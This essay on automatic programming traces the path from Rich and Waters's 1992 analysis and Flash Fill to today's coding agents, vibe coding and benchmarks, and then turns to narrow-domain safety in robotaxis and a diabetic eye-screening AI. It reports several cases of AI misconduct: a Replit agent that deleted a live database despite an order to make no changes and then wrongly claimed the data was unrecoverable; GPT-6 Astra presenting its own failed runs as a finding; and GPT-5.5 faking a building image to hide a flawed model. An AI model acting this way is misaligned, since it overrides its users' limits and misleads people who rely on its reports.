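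In programming by example, the user gives pairs of inputs and outputs, and the system finds a program that fits them. For the octal reader, the user might specify that "132" gives 90, "56" gives 46, and "380" gives −1 because 8 isn't an octal digit. Even a person would struggle to guess the rule from these examples, which also don't show how to handle a plus sign, a leading zero, or two numbers separated by a space. More examples would help, but beyond a certain point it is easier to write a formal description. Rich and Waters concluded that examples were useful only alongside other descriptions or in a domain where the possible programs were already highly restricted.

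Microsoft later built a very popular product for such a domain. Flash Fill, part of Excel since 2013, fills in a column of text after the user types an example or two. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) explains that it searches for programs in a small language that can only manipulate text. Many programs can still fit the examples. If a column contains "Ada Lovelace" and the user types "A. Lovelace" beside it, the user could want each person's first initial and surname, or the letter A before every surname. Flash Fill ranks the candidates and picks the simplest or most plausible one.

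Flash Fill produces fixed text, so its results don't change when the data does. Microsoft has since added Formula by Example, which produces an ordinary Excel formula that updates automatically. It became available to Copilot subscribers in Excel for Windows in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Both features need reasonably consistent data (ICAEW, *Formula by Example like Flash Fill but actually useful*), so they may not work on a column that mixes several ways of writing names.

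### The edge of the domain

Users of a narrow system sooner or later want something just outside its domain. Barstow's φ0, the prototype for analysing oil wells, let analysts use icons and menus in their own notation. It could produce the kind of test program that took them hours or days to write in seconds or minutes. But it couldn't express conditions, and Barstow concluded that systems like his often have tight boundaries and are "almost useless" outside them.

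He saw two remedies, widening the boundaries or making it convenient to mix machine-written code with handwritten code. Handwritten code brings the programmer back, so a system that relies on it outside its boundaries is no longer fully automatic there. Another possibility is to combine several narrow systems, each covering its own subject. Rich and Waters considered this a key unsolved problem, since systems that offered more than one special-purpose language let users combine the languages only in simple ways.

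METEO, the weather translator, recognised the sentences it couldn't handle and sent them to a person. This works for translation because each sentence can be translated separately, but a program missing one condition may be useless as a whole.

Spreadsheets have a much wider domain than φ0, and their users went beyond it by learning to program. Spreadsheets turned many of their users into programmers, although people first hoped they would do away with programming. *TableTalk* (2025), which presents an AI assistant for building spreadsheets, treats spreadsheet users as programmers because they have to organise data, break a problem into steps and find the right functions.

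In September 2025, Microsoft released an early version of Agent Mode, an AI agent for Excel that plans a task in several steps, edits the workbook, checks the result and corrects errors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has described picking one cell in a data-centre workbook and asking the agent to examine its formula and build five new sheets, one for each scenario. Clubic's *Copilot dans Excel* reports that he also conceded that earlier models hadn't been good enough for such work. At launch, Agent Mode scored 57.2% on a test built from questions in Excel forums, while people scored 71.3%.

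In August 2025 Microsoft also announced a simpler tool, the COPILOT() function, which let users write a request in plain English inside a formula. It advised them not to use the function for numerical calculations, which limited its usefulness in a spreadsheet. Microsoft later said it would withdraw the function on 14 September 2026 because Excel had better ways to reach the same AI (TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* (2026)).

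In harder tests, small mistakes spoil whole workbooks. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 business tasks that require changing nearly 600 cells on average, and one wrong cell fails the task. This standard is strict but seems fair for a workbook that other people will rely on. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, got 34.89% of the tasks fully right. In financial modelling, it got about 90% of the necessary cells right but only 34% of the workbooks. In debugging, where it had to locate the errors itself, it completely repaired 12% of the workbooks.

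Newer models still fail often on hard requests. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests models on 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with the file it concerned. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met every requirement in 38.3% of its attempts, and the median score was 19.3%. The professionals based their requests on work where AI had already failed them, so these figures probably exaggerate how often AI fails on ordinary requests.

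In one task, a model had to list the tenancies that met certain conditions. It missed three that qualified only because the tenant could end the lease early. Those three were on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of them. Garre and colleagues note that people who use a file every day know which sheet is out of date and what "ready" means, but this information is rarely written in the file.

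This is the domain knowledge problem again, which Flash Fill could avoid because it only had to find patterns in text. An agent that answers questions about leases, insurance and medical forms works only in Excel, but its subject matter is nearly as broad as a general-purpose system's. Moving from Flash Fill to such an agent therefore gives up most of the narrow scope that made Flash Fill practical.

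Agents can also make a workbook harder for its owner to use. *MBABench* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheet work, found that the Excel agents from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to enter a calculated number where a professional would have used a formula. The number may be correct at first, but it won't change when someone updates the sales forecast.

### Assistant: the expert stays in charge

The Programmer's Apprentice project took the remaining approach, giving up full automation. Its code-writing tool, KBEmacs, was an editor with a library of what Rich and Waters called clichés, standard combinations of code that programmers use often. A cliché has a fixed part, gaps to fill, and rules about what can fill them. The "simple report" cliché, for instance, has gaps for a title, column headings, a data source and a closing summary.

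In the main example, a programmer wants a report of the repairs on a piece of equipment and types five commands. They tell KBEmacs, in effect, to:

- start a simple report with a given name
- take its data by following the links from a unit to its repairs
- ask the person running the program which unit to report on
- put that unit's code in the title
- leave out the summary

KBEmacs turned the five commands into 55 lines of Ada, a programming language. The program opens and closes the files, asks again if someone enters an invalid code, starts a new page when the old one is full, and handles errors. The commands didn't specify any of this behavior, which came from the clichés. Rich and Waters thought that the benefits of automatic programming came almost entirely from reusing such knowledge.

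The programmer saw ordinary Ada throughout and could edit it by hand at any time, after which KBEmacs analysed the new text and carried on. Reaching the limits of an assistant is therefore much less of a problem than reaching the limits of φ0 was, because the programmer can write any part for which the library has no suitable cliché. This lets an assistant be general-purpose, but it also means an end user can't replace the programmer. Someone has to know that the job calls for a "chain enumeration", notice when the library has nothing suitable, and write the missing code.

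The project's Requirements Apprentice helped with an earlier stage, turning a vague request into a precise one. In the published example, an analyst describes a database for a university library. The tool starts with no information about libraries, but it has a general concept of a "repository", a place that stores items, lends them to patrons and has staff.

The analyst tells the tool that a library is a repository of books and that an ISBN, the number printed on a book, uniquely identifies a book. Later the analyst defines an operation, "unshelf", that removes a book, and another, "unshelf all", that removes all the books with a given ISBN. The tool flags these as the same operation because, by the earlier definition, only one book can have a given ISBN.

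The analyst then sees the real mistake, which is that "book" has meant both a title, which has an ISBN, and a physical copy, of which the library may own several. The confusion was already in the published test problem that the example was based on. To correct the mistake, the tool shows each earlier statement that uses "book" and asks whether to change it to "copy of book". The analyst changes the statement that the library stores books but keeps the one about the ISBN.

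The Requirements Apprentice found a contradiction, and a person worked out its cause. A librarian could have explained at once that two copies share an ISBN, but the tool wasn't designed for librarians. It reported the problem as a conflict between definitions, and when the analyst asked why, it printed a chain of logical steps based on more than twenty premises. Rich and Waters admitted that the tool needed better explanations.

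AI code completion is the most direct descendant of KBEmacs. As a programmer types, a language model suggests the next few lines, and the programmer accepts, edits or ignores them. The programmer doesn't have to learn a library of clichés, because the model learned common patterns from its training data and predicts from the surrounding code which one is needed. But the model's suggestions can look right and be wrong, so the programmer has to read them carefully, whereas KBEmacs combined clichés according to definite rules.

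Gorelik (2026), in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, finds the old division of labour still in place. The apprentice was supposed to handle the routine details while the human made the higher-level decisions and checked the work. Gorelik, who teaches in a computer science department and uses Claude Code every day, describes working with it in almost the same way. Gorelik most values that it stops before building anything and makes its user state assumptions and explain the reasons for them, much as the Requirements Apprentice did for the analyst. This is one programmer's experience, though, and Claude Code can also work by itself for long stretches, which the apprentice never could.

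### How widely people used the tools of 1992

Rich and Waters estimated how many sites used each kind of commercial tool. Most academic work on automatic programming had not yet affected these products.

| Kind of tool | Approach | Use in 1992 | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query systems | Narrow-domain | No count given, but standard for simple applications | Unsuitable for complex applications |
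| Fourth-generation languages (for business software) | Bottom-up | About 10,000 sites | Slow programs, hard to combine with existing ones |
| Program generators (similar, but they produce COBOL) | Bottom-up, with a narrower range | About 1,000 sites | Narrow range, hard to combine with existing code |
| Very high-level languages for prototypes | Bottom-up | Probably no more than 100 sites | Couldn't produce code efficient enough for real use |
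| High-level design aids | Assistant | Several thousand sites | Left the user to write the code, poor links to other tools |
| Project management tools | Assistant | No count given, but becoming normal in large projects | Modest help |

The counts are rough, and because a site could be a small office or a large bank, they are a poor measure of how much work each tool did. Still, the most ambitious general-purpose languages seem to have had the fewest users. The very high-level languages, SETL's relatives, were the one area where academic research had significantly affected commercial products, and they reached perhaps a hundred sites. The business languages gave up end-user orientation and some generality, and reached about a hundred times as many. Even they were far from replacing COBOL, partly because companies already had large COBOL systems that new programs had to work with.

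Gorelik recounts that COBOL's designers agreed in 1959 that more people should be able to program, and made the language read like English for that reason. In 1981 James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*, which popularised fourth-generation languages. According to Gorelik, the database language SQL, spreadsheets and report builders lasted from that period.

Rich and Waters expected better tools to lead to bigger programs, not fewer programmers, because demand for software grows readily when it becomes cheaper to produce. American job figures up to 2019 fit this prediction. According to Gorelik, in 2000 the United States had about 700,000 "computer programmers", who write code to someone else's design, and about as many "software developers", who also decide what to build. By 2019 it had 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers.

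## Do coding agents now offer all three at once?

Rich and Waters based their argument on what AI lacked in 1988, so better AI could prove them wrong. Coding agents are the obvious test, since they write and change software and people who have never programmed use them every day. Whether the claim still holds depends on the size of the program and on who can tell if it works.

### How an agent writes a program

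An agent is a language model plus a "harness", the software that lets the model open files, search them and run commands. Suppose the treasurer of the sports club asks one for a program to track membership fees. The agent typically works like this:

1. It reads the request and any files that come with it, such as a spreadsheet of members.
2. It plans the parts of the program, perhaps a list of members, a record of payments and a page showing who owes money.
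3. It writes the code.
4. It runs the program and a set of tests. A test checks that a given input produces the expected output, for example that a member who joins in March owes ten-twelfths of the yearly fee.
5. If something fails, it reads the error message, changes the code and tries again until everything passes.

KBEmacs and code completion left the last two steps to the programmer. An agent that does them itself can correct many of its mistakes, but only those that an error message or a test reveals. The agent also wrote the test about March. If the club charges everyone the full fee, the program and the test contain the same wrong guess, so the program passes the test.

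Agents have largely removed the obstacle that Rich and Waters considered decisive, the lack of expert knowledge in every subject. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 deliberately varied jobs. From a single prompt, it turned a small USB keyboard into a game console. It found no public instructions, so it worked out the controls from the code of two existing apps and then wrote six games. Asked to launch a business, it proposed a newsletter for people who sell equipment to cities and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues, without Mollick having to explain how cities buy things like playgrounds.

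But an agent with broad knowledge of accounting can still have no information about this club's accounts. Matt Welsh, a computer scientist at Palantir, compares instructing a language model to asking a friend to pick up some grapefruit, which people do without giving step-by-step directions (Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*). That request works because almost any grapefruit will do. An agent would do less well if it had to guess which of two refund policies the club's committee had voted for.

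### Experts in charge: the Bun port

The most impressive projects had an expert in charge. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. He wrote it mainly in a language called Zig. In May 2026 he had Claude translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun.

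The job took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use at list prices, with around 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he isn't neutral. But the new version has run inside Anthropic's coding tool since June, and he describes in some detail what went wrong.

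Sumner was closely involved in the translation. Before any coding started, he spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files, then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When they made mistakes, he changed their instructions instead of repairing the code himself. When the agents interfered with each other's work through the shared version-control system, he banned the commands that caused it. Later he noticed long comments justifying awkward workarounds, and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it.

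Each piece of code went to two other copies of Claude, whose only task was to find reasons it was wrong. They didn't see the first copy's reasoning. Sumner separated the roles because he thinks a model that has just written code is biased towards accepting it, as a human author would be.

The first draft took about two days and didn't compile. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents then fixed around 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours. After that they worked through the failing tests.

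The agents also had a nearly complete specification, which an end user almost never has. They could answer almost any question about what Bun should do by reading the old code. Bun's tests, which make over a million checks, were written in TypeScript, a different language from either version's, so they worked equally well on both. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, credits the tests with letting the agents automate much of the port.

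Even this specification had gaps. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke afterwards, all of which his team has fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. Zig, for example, always runs an instruction placed inside one kind of check, but Rust's compiler removes the equivalent check, along with the instruction, from the version that users receive. One of these instructions added a file to a list that Bun's development server needed, so the server broke in some projects even though it worked in the developers' own builds. In another case, an agent left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

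Agents can also build large programs without an existing one to copy. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. More than 1,000 subagents worked on it for eight days. The result starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen, permanent file storage and an installer. But a prototype is much easier to get right than a replacement for software that millions of people use, because nobody yet depends on how the prototype behaves.

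In Rich and Waters's terms, the Bun port took the assistant approach. Sumner wrote very little code but decided how to divide the work, which problems mattered and when the result was good enough to use. He was also the person who wanted the result, so the port doesn't show whether an end user could have obtained it.

### Vibe coding

People who use coding agents to build software they can't read provide the direct test. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a way of programming in which he would "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back in without comment. If that didn't help, he asked for random changes until the error went away. He called this "vibe coding", and the term soon came to cover people with no programming experience who build apps by describing them.

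Karpathy is an expert, however, and so were the people in the first studies. For *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) found 35 videos of recorded sessions on YouTube and Twitch and analysed the five best in detail, about eight and a half hours in total. They concluded that programmers still used their expertise, but now to give the AI the right context, scan its code quickly and decide when to take over by hand. They had planned to compare programmers with non-programmers, but none of the videos they chose from featured anyone without programming expertise.

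Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025), in *Good Vibrations?*, drew on 134 Reddit and LinkedIn posts with more than 5,000 comments, and interviewed 11 people who had tried vibe coding. People repeatedly complained about specifying what they wanted, unreliable results, debugging, and having to review so much code. People who post about vibe coding aren't a random sample of those who try it, so the study can identify problems but not how often projects fail.

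*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) measured how often AI-written construction safety programs fail, though it tested rather weak models. Uddin collected 150 requests for small safety tools, such as a calculator for how much clearance a falling worker needs to avoid hitting the ground. A third of the requests imitated a safety manager, a third a foreman in a hurry and a third an ordinary worker. Three models wrote a program for each request. Of the 450 programs, 384 ran without crashing, and 174 of those, or 45%, got the safety rules wrong. Uddin calls these silent failures, because the user sees a confident answer and no error message.

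The models invented missing facts more often when the imaginary user knew less, in 65% of the programs for safety managers, 82% for foremen and 87% for workers. A worker might ask about a trench without mentioning the soil type, which affects how likely the sides are to collapse, and get a program that assumes one.

These numbers exaggerate the problem for today's agents. The models were small and old, and another model wrote the requests. Uddin also told the models to fill in realistic values for anything missing and forbade them to write programs that asked the user for information, so the invented facts partly reflect his instructions. Another AI did the grading, though two software developers who checked 90 of the programs mostly agreed with it. The experiment is better evidence about users than about models, because a foreman who needs the calculator is less likely to be able to spot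 a wrong safety factor in its code.

End users can't always prevent even very visible mistakes. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets people make software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no more changes. It then deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and told him that he couldn't restore the data, though he later did. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the database an agent works on from the one customers use.

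A professional team would normally have kept those databases separate from the start. Lemkin knew what he wanted and said so, so more domain knowledge wouldn't have helped. He lacked the programmer's habit of assuming that something will go wrong and limiting the damage in advance. Replit could supply that protection for all its users at once, without needing an expert to work on each user's behalf. This is a promising way to make such tools safer, but it works only for dangers the company has thought of.

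### Requests that leave something out

Lemkin's instruction was clear. Most requests leave out more, and the agent then has to guess or ask.

Requests that real users had trouble with are a good test of this. According to Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities started with 37,463 requests from 26,314 real coding sessions. They looked for signs of frustration, such as a user rephrasing a request several times or undoing the agent's changes by hand. Experts turned the best examples into 273 tasks and wrote 2,331 criteria that the agents couldn't see.

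The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 69.9% of the criteria on average but all of them in only 26.4% of the tasks. It fully completed 41% of the small edits, where part of the instructions could come from an image, a recording or a document, and 17.9% of the tasks that required connected changes across a whole project.

Small errors add up on these real requests, as in the treasurer's case. Each task has between eight and nine criteria on average, so an agent that met each one independently with a 70% chance would complete only about 5% of the tasks. The actual figure is five times higher because the failures cluster, with some tasks going entirely right and others badly wrong. The researchers chose requests that an agent had already failed, so agents should do better on ordinary requests.

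It also matters whether a system says what it can't do, because end users may not know. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that could only read and write text. In 450 of them, the user seemed to assume it could do something else, such as open a web page, run code or remember an earlier chat. The chatbot clearly refused in only a minority of these cases. Among the most common misunderstandings, it refused least often when it could most easily make up an answer. Agents now have most of the missing abilities, so these mistakes are out of date, but a user who can't see how an agent got its answer can still be misled in the same way.

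An obvious remedy is for the agent to ask questions, as Claude Code and some others already do. But an agent can only ask about gaps it notices. If it assumes that clubs charge new members by the month, it won't ask what someone who joins in March owes.

Giving examples may work better. Pimenova and colleagues describe earlier research in which people showed a model what they wanted with example inputs and outputs, then ran the code against them. Good examples improved the code more than programming expertise did, and worked better than having the model ask clarifying questions. The treasurer needs no technical knowledge to write "Ana joined in March and should pay the full $120", and the agent can turn that into a test that doesn't depend on its own guess.

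### How good is unsupervised work?

Agents do very well on small, clearly described jobs. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks in Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, with three attempts at each. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts and usually needed about five minutes. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, reports that the best agent completed 62 of 65 real changes to the company's software at least once in three attempts. That software has 17 million lines of code, not counting tests, so size alone doesn't prevent agents from succeeding. The success rate was 55% for changes that involved two programming languages and 80% for those in Java alone.

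But in the Snowflake test, the agent received a description of what to build and was judged by tests that the company's engineers had already written. An end user supplies neither. Professionals also hold each other's work to a higher standard than passing the tests.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around that higher standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company asked open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to write criteria for whether they would merge a change. A change that breaks any "blocking" criterion scores zero.

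The second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Weaker models were much further behind than before. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, fell from 47.5% on the previous version to 26.3%. These are average scores, not the proportion of changes a maintainer would accept.

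Cognition's explanation sounds a lot like Rich and Waters's. The company reports from its own experience with Devin that models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change, so people have to step in.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI went beyond code and tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over entirely. The best two models scored 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then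 presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

This mistake is worse than a crash because a reader who didn't know how to run such an experiment might well believe the finding. Hong and colleagues note that the same work from an employee would need to be revised or rejected.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

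Epoch's researchers can recognise when an agent does their kind of work badly, but end users often can't. If an agent couldn't find a file it needed and didn't report this, an expert might still notice that the results couldn't have come from that file, whereas an end user would probably have only the agent's report to rely on.

### Is the trade-off dissolving, or is it now about checking?

People who think the trade-off is disappearing can point to how fast these scores have risen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 the share of research tasks the company's agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The top score on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete paid freelance projects as well as a professional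 did, rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch had to drop one task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. On this view, the remaining failures will go away too, as Bar-Hillel's playpen problem did.

The other view is that agents have made software easy to produce but not equally easy to check for correctness, so experts who used to write programs now have to judge them. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, similarly argues that AI tools are more helpful to people who know more about a field, and that senior engineers will still have to shape and constrain what AI produces. Narayanan's emphasis on reliability also fits this view, since people have to check the work of an agent that fails unpredictably.

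The Remote Labor Index is the best support for this second view. Its organisers tried replacing their human judges with AI, which scored GPT-5.5's work almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose actual 3D model was flawed. Someone had to open the model in the right software to notice, which most of an architect's clients cannot do.

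Progress on checking is also possible. The reviewing agents caught many real bugs in Bun before they reached users, and error messages and tests let an agent correct a lot without help. This works best when something outside the agent, such as an old program, a compiler or a user's example, determines what is correct. The second view therefore describes the present better, but it may not always hold. As agents score higher on hard tasks, less software will need an expert's check, even if nobody solves the problem of judging open-ended work.

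### For which software do all three hold?

If an expert must check a result before anyone can safely use it, the user still depends on that expert and the system isn't fully automatic. The useful questions are therefore whether the person who asked for a program can tell that it works, and what happens if they are wrong.

| Software | Can the end user check it? | Do all three properties hold? |
|---|---|---|
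| A game, a personal web page or a chart | Yes, by using it | Yes |
| A fee tracker for a small club | Mostly, by trying cases with known answers | Usually, since mistakes are cheap to correct |
| A shop's website that stores customers' details | Its appearance, but not its security | No |
| A calculator for safe trenches | Only with the knowledge it is meant to replace | No |
| A change to a large program that many people rely on | No, only its maintainers can | No |

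These judgements rest on uneven evidence. Nobody seems to have measured, for today's best agents, how often people without programming experience end up with software that still works a year later. The judgement in the first row is the most secure. With current agents, Rich and Waters's claim no longer holds for small programs of this kind.

In the last three rows, either the user can't see the mistake or it harms someone else. Program size matters less than one might expect, since a 50-line trench calculator can put people in danger, while the games Mollick got for his keyboard could have many bugs without hurting anyone.

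A program can also become riskier when it is used more widely, even if nobody changes its code. The treasurer's fee tracker is harmless while the treasurer checks it against the bank statement each month. If a national federation adopts it for 400 clubs and adds card payments, it needs someone who can read the code, and the treasurer who made it may be the least likely to realise this.

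## Does a narrower domain make an automatic system safer?

The treasurer's fee tracker was harmless until it left the setting where the treasurer could check it. Engineers who build safety-critical systems try to describe such a setting in advance and keep the system inside it. Restricting a system this way usually makes accidents less likely, as long as the developers tested it in the conditions its users will meet. It does much less to stop people who want to cause harm.

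### What a boundary does

Suppose a robotaxi drives only on one city's streets, never on freeways or in snow. Its developers have fewer kinds of situation to prepare it for. They can list the city's hazards, such as tram crossings, schools and a junction with a confusing traffic light, which nobody could do for every road in the world. Their test drives can also closely resemble the trips that passengers will take. Most of the car's mistakes will happen at fairly low speed.

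Crash data show the effect of speed. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined 736 crashes involving cars with Level 4 automation, including cars on supervised test drives. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They thought this was possible for 18% of the crashes on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less and 44% of those on roads with limits above 45 mph, though the second group had only 16 crashes.

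Limiting a system to a narrow domain helps only if something detects when the system leaves it. A self-driving car can easily stay inside a mapped area because it can track its location. Detecting that water is too deep to drive through or that a lane is closed is much harder, and Waymo's cars had this problem with flooded roads in Texas and a construction zone in California.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

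In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drove in 2013. If a driverless car had exactly the same death rate, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be:

```
(1 − 0.0000000109)^n
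```

This chance shrinks as the miles add up. Once it has fallen to 5%, a developer whose cars have had no deaths can be 95% confident that their death rate is no higher than the human one. Solving for *n* gives:

```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles
```

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

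More common events take far fewer miles to measure. Showing that a car is better than human drivers also takes many more miles than showing that it is no worse. The second row of this table assumes that the cars are 20% better and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
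|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the event never happens in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The 275-million-mile figure is for a car that drives everywhere, with all miles counted alike. Suppose a company wants the same assurance about each of ten kinds of conditions, such as snow, fog and mountain roads. If good results in one condition don't predict results in the others, the company needs to drive 275 million miles without a death in each condition, or 2.75 billion altogether. The fleet of 100 cars would take about 125 years to drive that far. A company that sticks to one kind of condition needs a tenth as many miles.

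The company could instead drive 275 million miles in a mixture of conditions, but a good average can hide a condition in which the car is dangerous. If 5% of those miles were in snow, and the car were ten times as deadly in snow as human drivers are on average, it would still have about a 22% chance of driving its snow miles without killing anyone.

The advantage of a narrow domain is probably less than tenfold, because a car that brakes well for pedestrians in the rain will probably brake well for them in fog. A narrow domain can also increase the number of miles needed to show that the car is safe. If the company chooses streets where human drivers have half the national death rate, showing that its cars match those drivers takes 550 million miles instead of 275 million.

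Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't prove a car is safe before release. They recommended simulations and other tests, small pilot projects, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. They also pointed out that when a test wrongly fails a car that is safer than people, the delay means human drivers go on having crashes the car would have avoided.

### Waymo's crash record

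Waymo's robotaxis have now driven enough miles to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers, but not their death rate. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places (roughly 180 instead of more than 1,000), and 95% fewer crashes causing a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

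The company left freeways out of both sides of the comparison and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the roughly one in three that go unreported to the police. But it couldn't adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow.

Waymo's mileage is very close to 275 million, but Kalra and Paddock's test requires those miles to be driven without a death. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small to judge them. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance. The test also assumes that the car stays the same, and Waymo has changed its software and cars many times.

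The main independent analysis is by Teoh and colleagues, who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They used police records for human drivers and federal crash reports for the robotaxis, and read each robotaxi report to decide whether a person would have called the police about it. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 3% higher.

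The two analyses found similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% in Waymo's and 81% in the independent one by Teoh and colleagues. Their estimates of the human crash rate differ much more. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's figure is for the denser streets its cars use and includes unreported crashes, while the other covers the wider urban area and only crashes reported to the police. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco by its own estimate and about 76% fewer by the other, which is still a large improvement.

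Teoh and colleagues mention several limitations. Judging which crashes people would report is subjective. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes they counted, 31 involved an empty car, so there were fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars and human drivers used different roads even within the same city.

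Other critics object to the human-driven cars used for comparison. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some argue that comparing expensive new cars with an average fleet that includes many old ones mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo has a reasonable answer in a study of insurance claims it did with the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complains that overall figures can be used as public relations to play down rare failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

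I would trust the overall finding that Waymo's cars crash much less than people on the streets where they operated.

This is weaker evidence that the narrow domain made the cars safer, since nobody has run the same cars outside it. An earlier study found that Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, had a crash rate 64% below the human rate, so the company seems to have stayed about as safe while its territory grew. That territory did not include freeways between 2021 and 2024. Waymo added them later, and its construction-zone trouble happened there.

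Nobody can yet say whether California's freeway ban made people there safer. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and many passengers who can't take a robotaxi will ride with a human driver instead.

A limited domain doesn't guarantee a good record either. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, also ran Level 4 cars in a few cities. In 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped its driverless service that October. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and Cruise never published enough mileage data for researchers to calculate its crash rate. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

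### A test for one eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors can usually treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for the disease without an eye specialist. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

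A member of staff at an ordinary doctor's office takes two photographs of each of the patient's eyes. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs are good enough and prompts the staff member to retake them if they aren't. Another looks for signs of retinopathy, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result. The result is either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that the system hasn't detected more than mild retinopathy.

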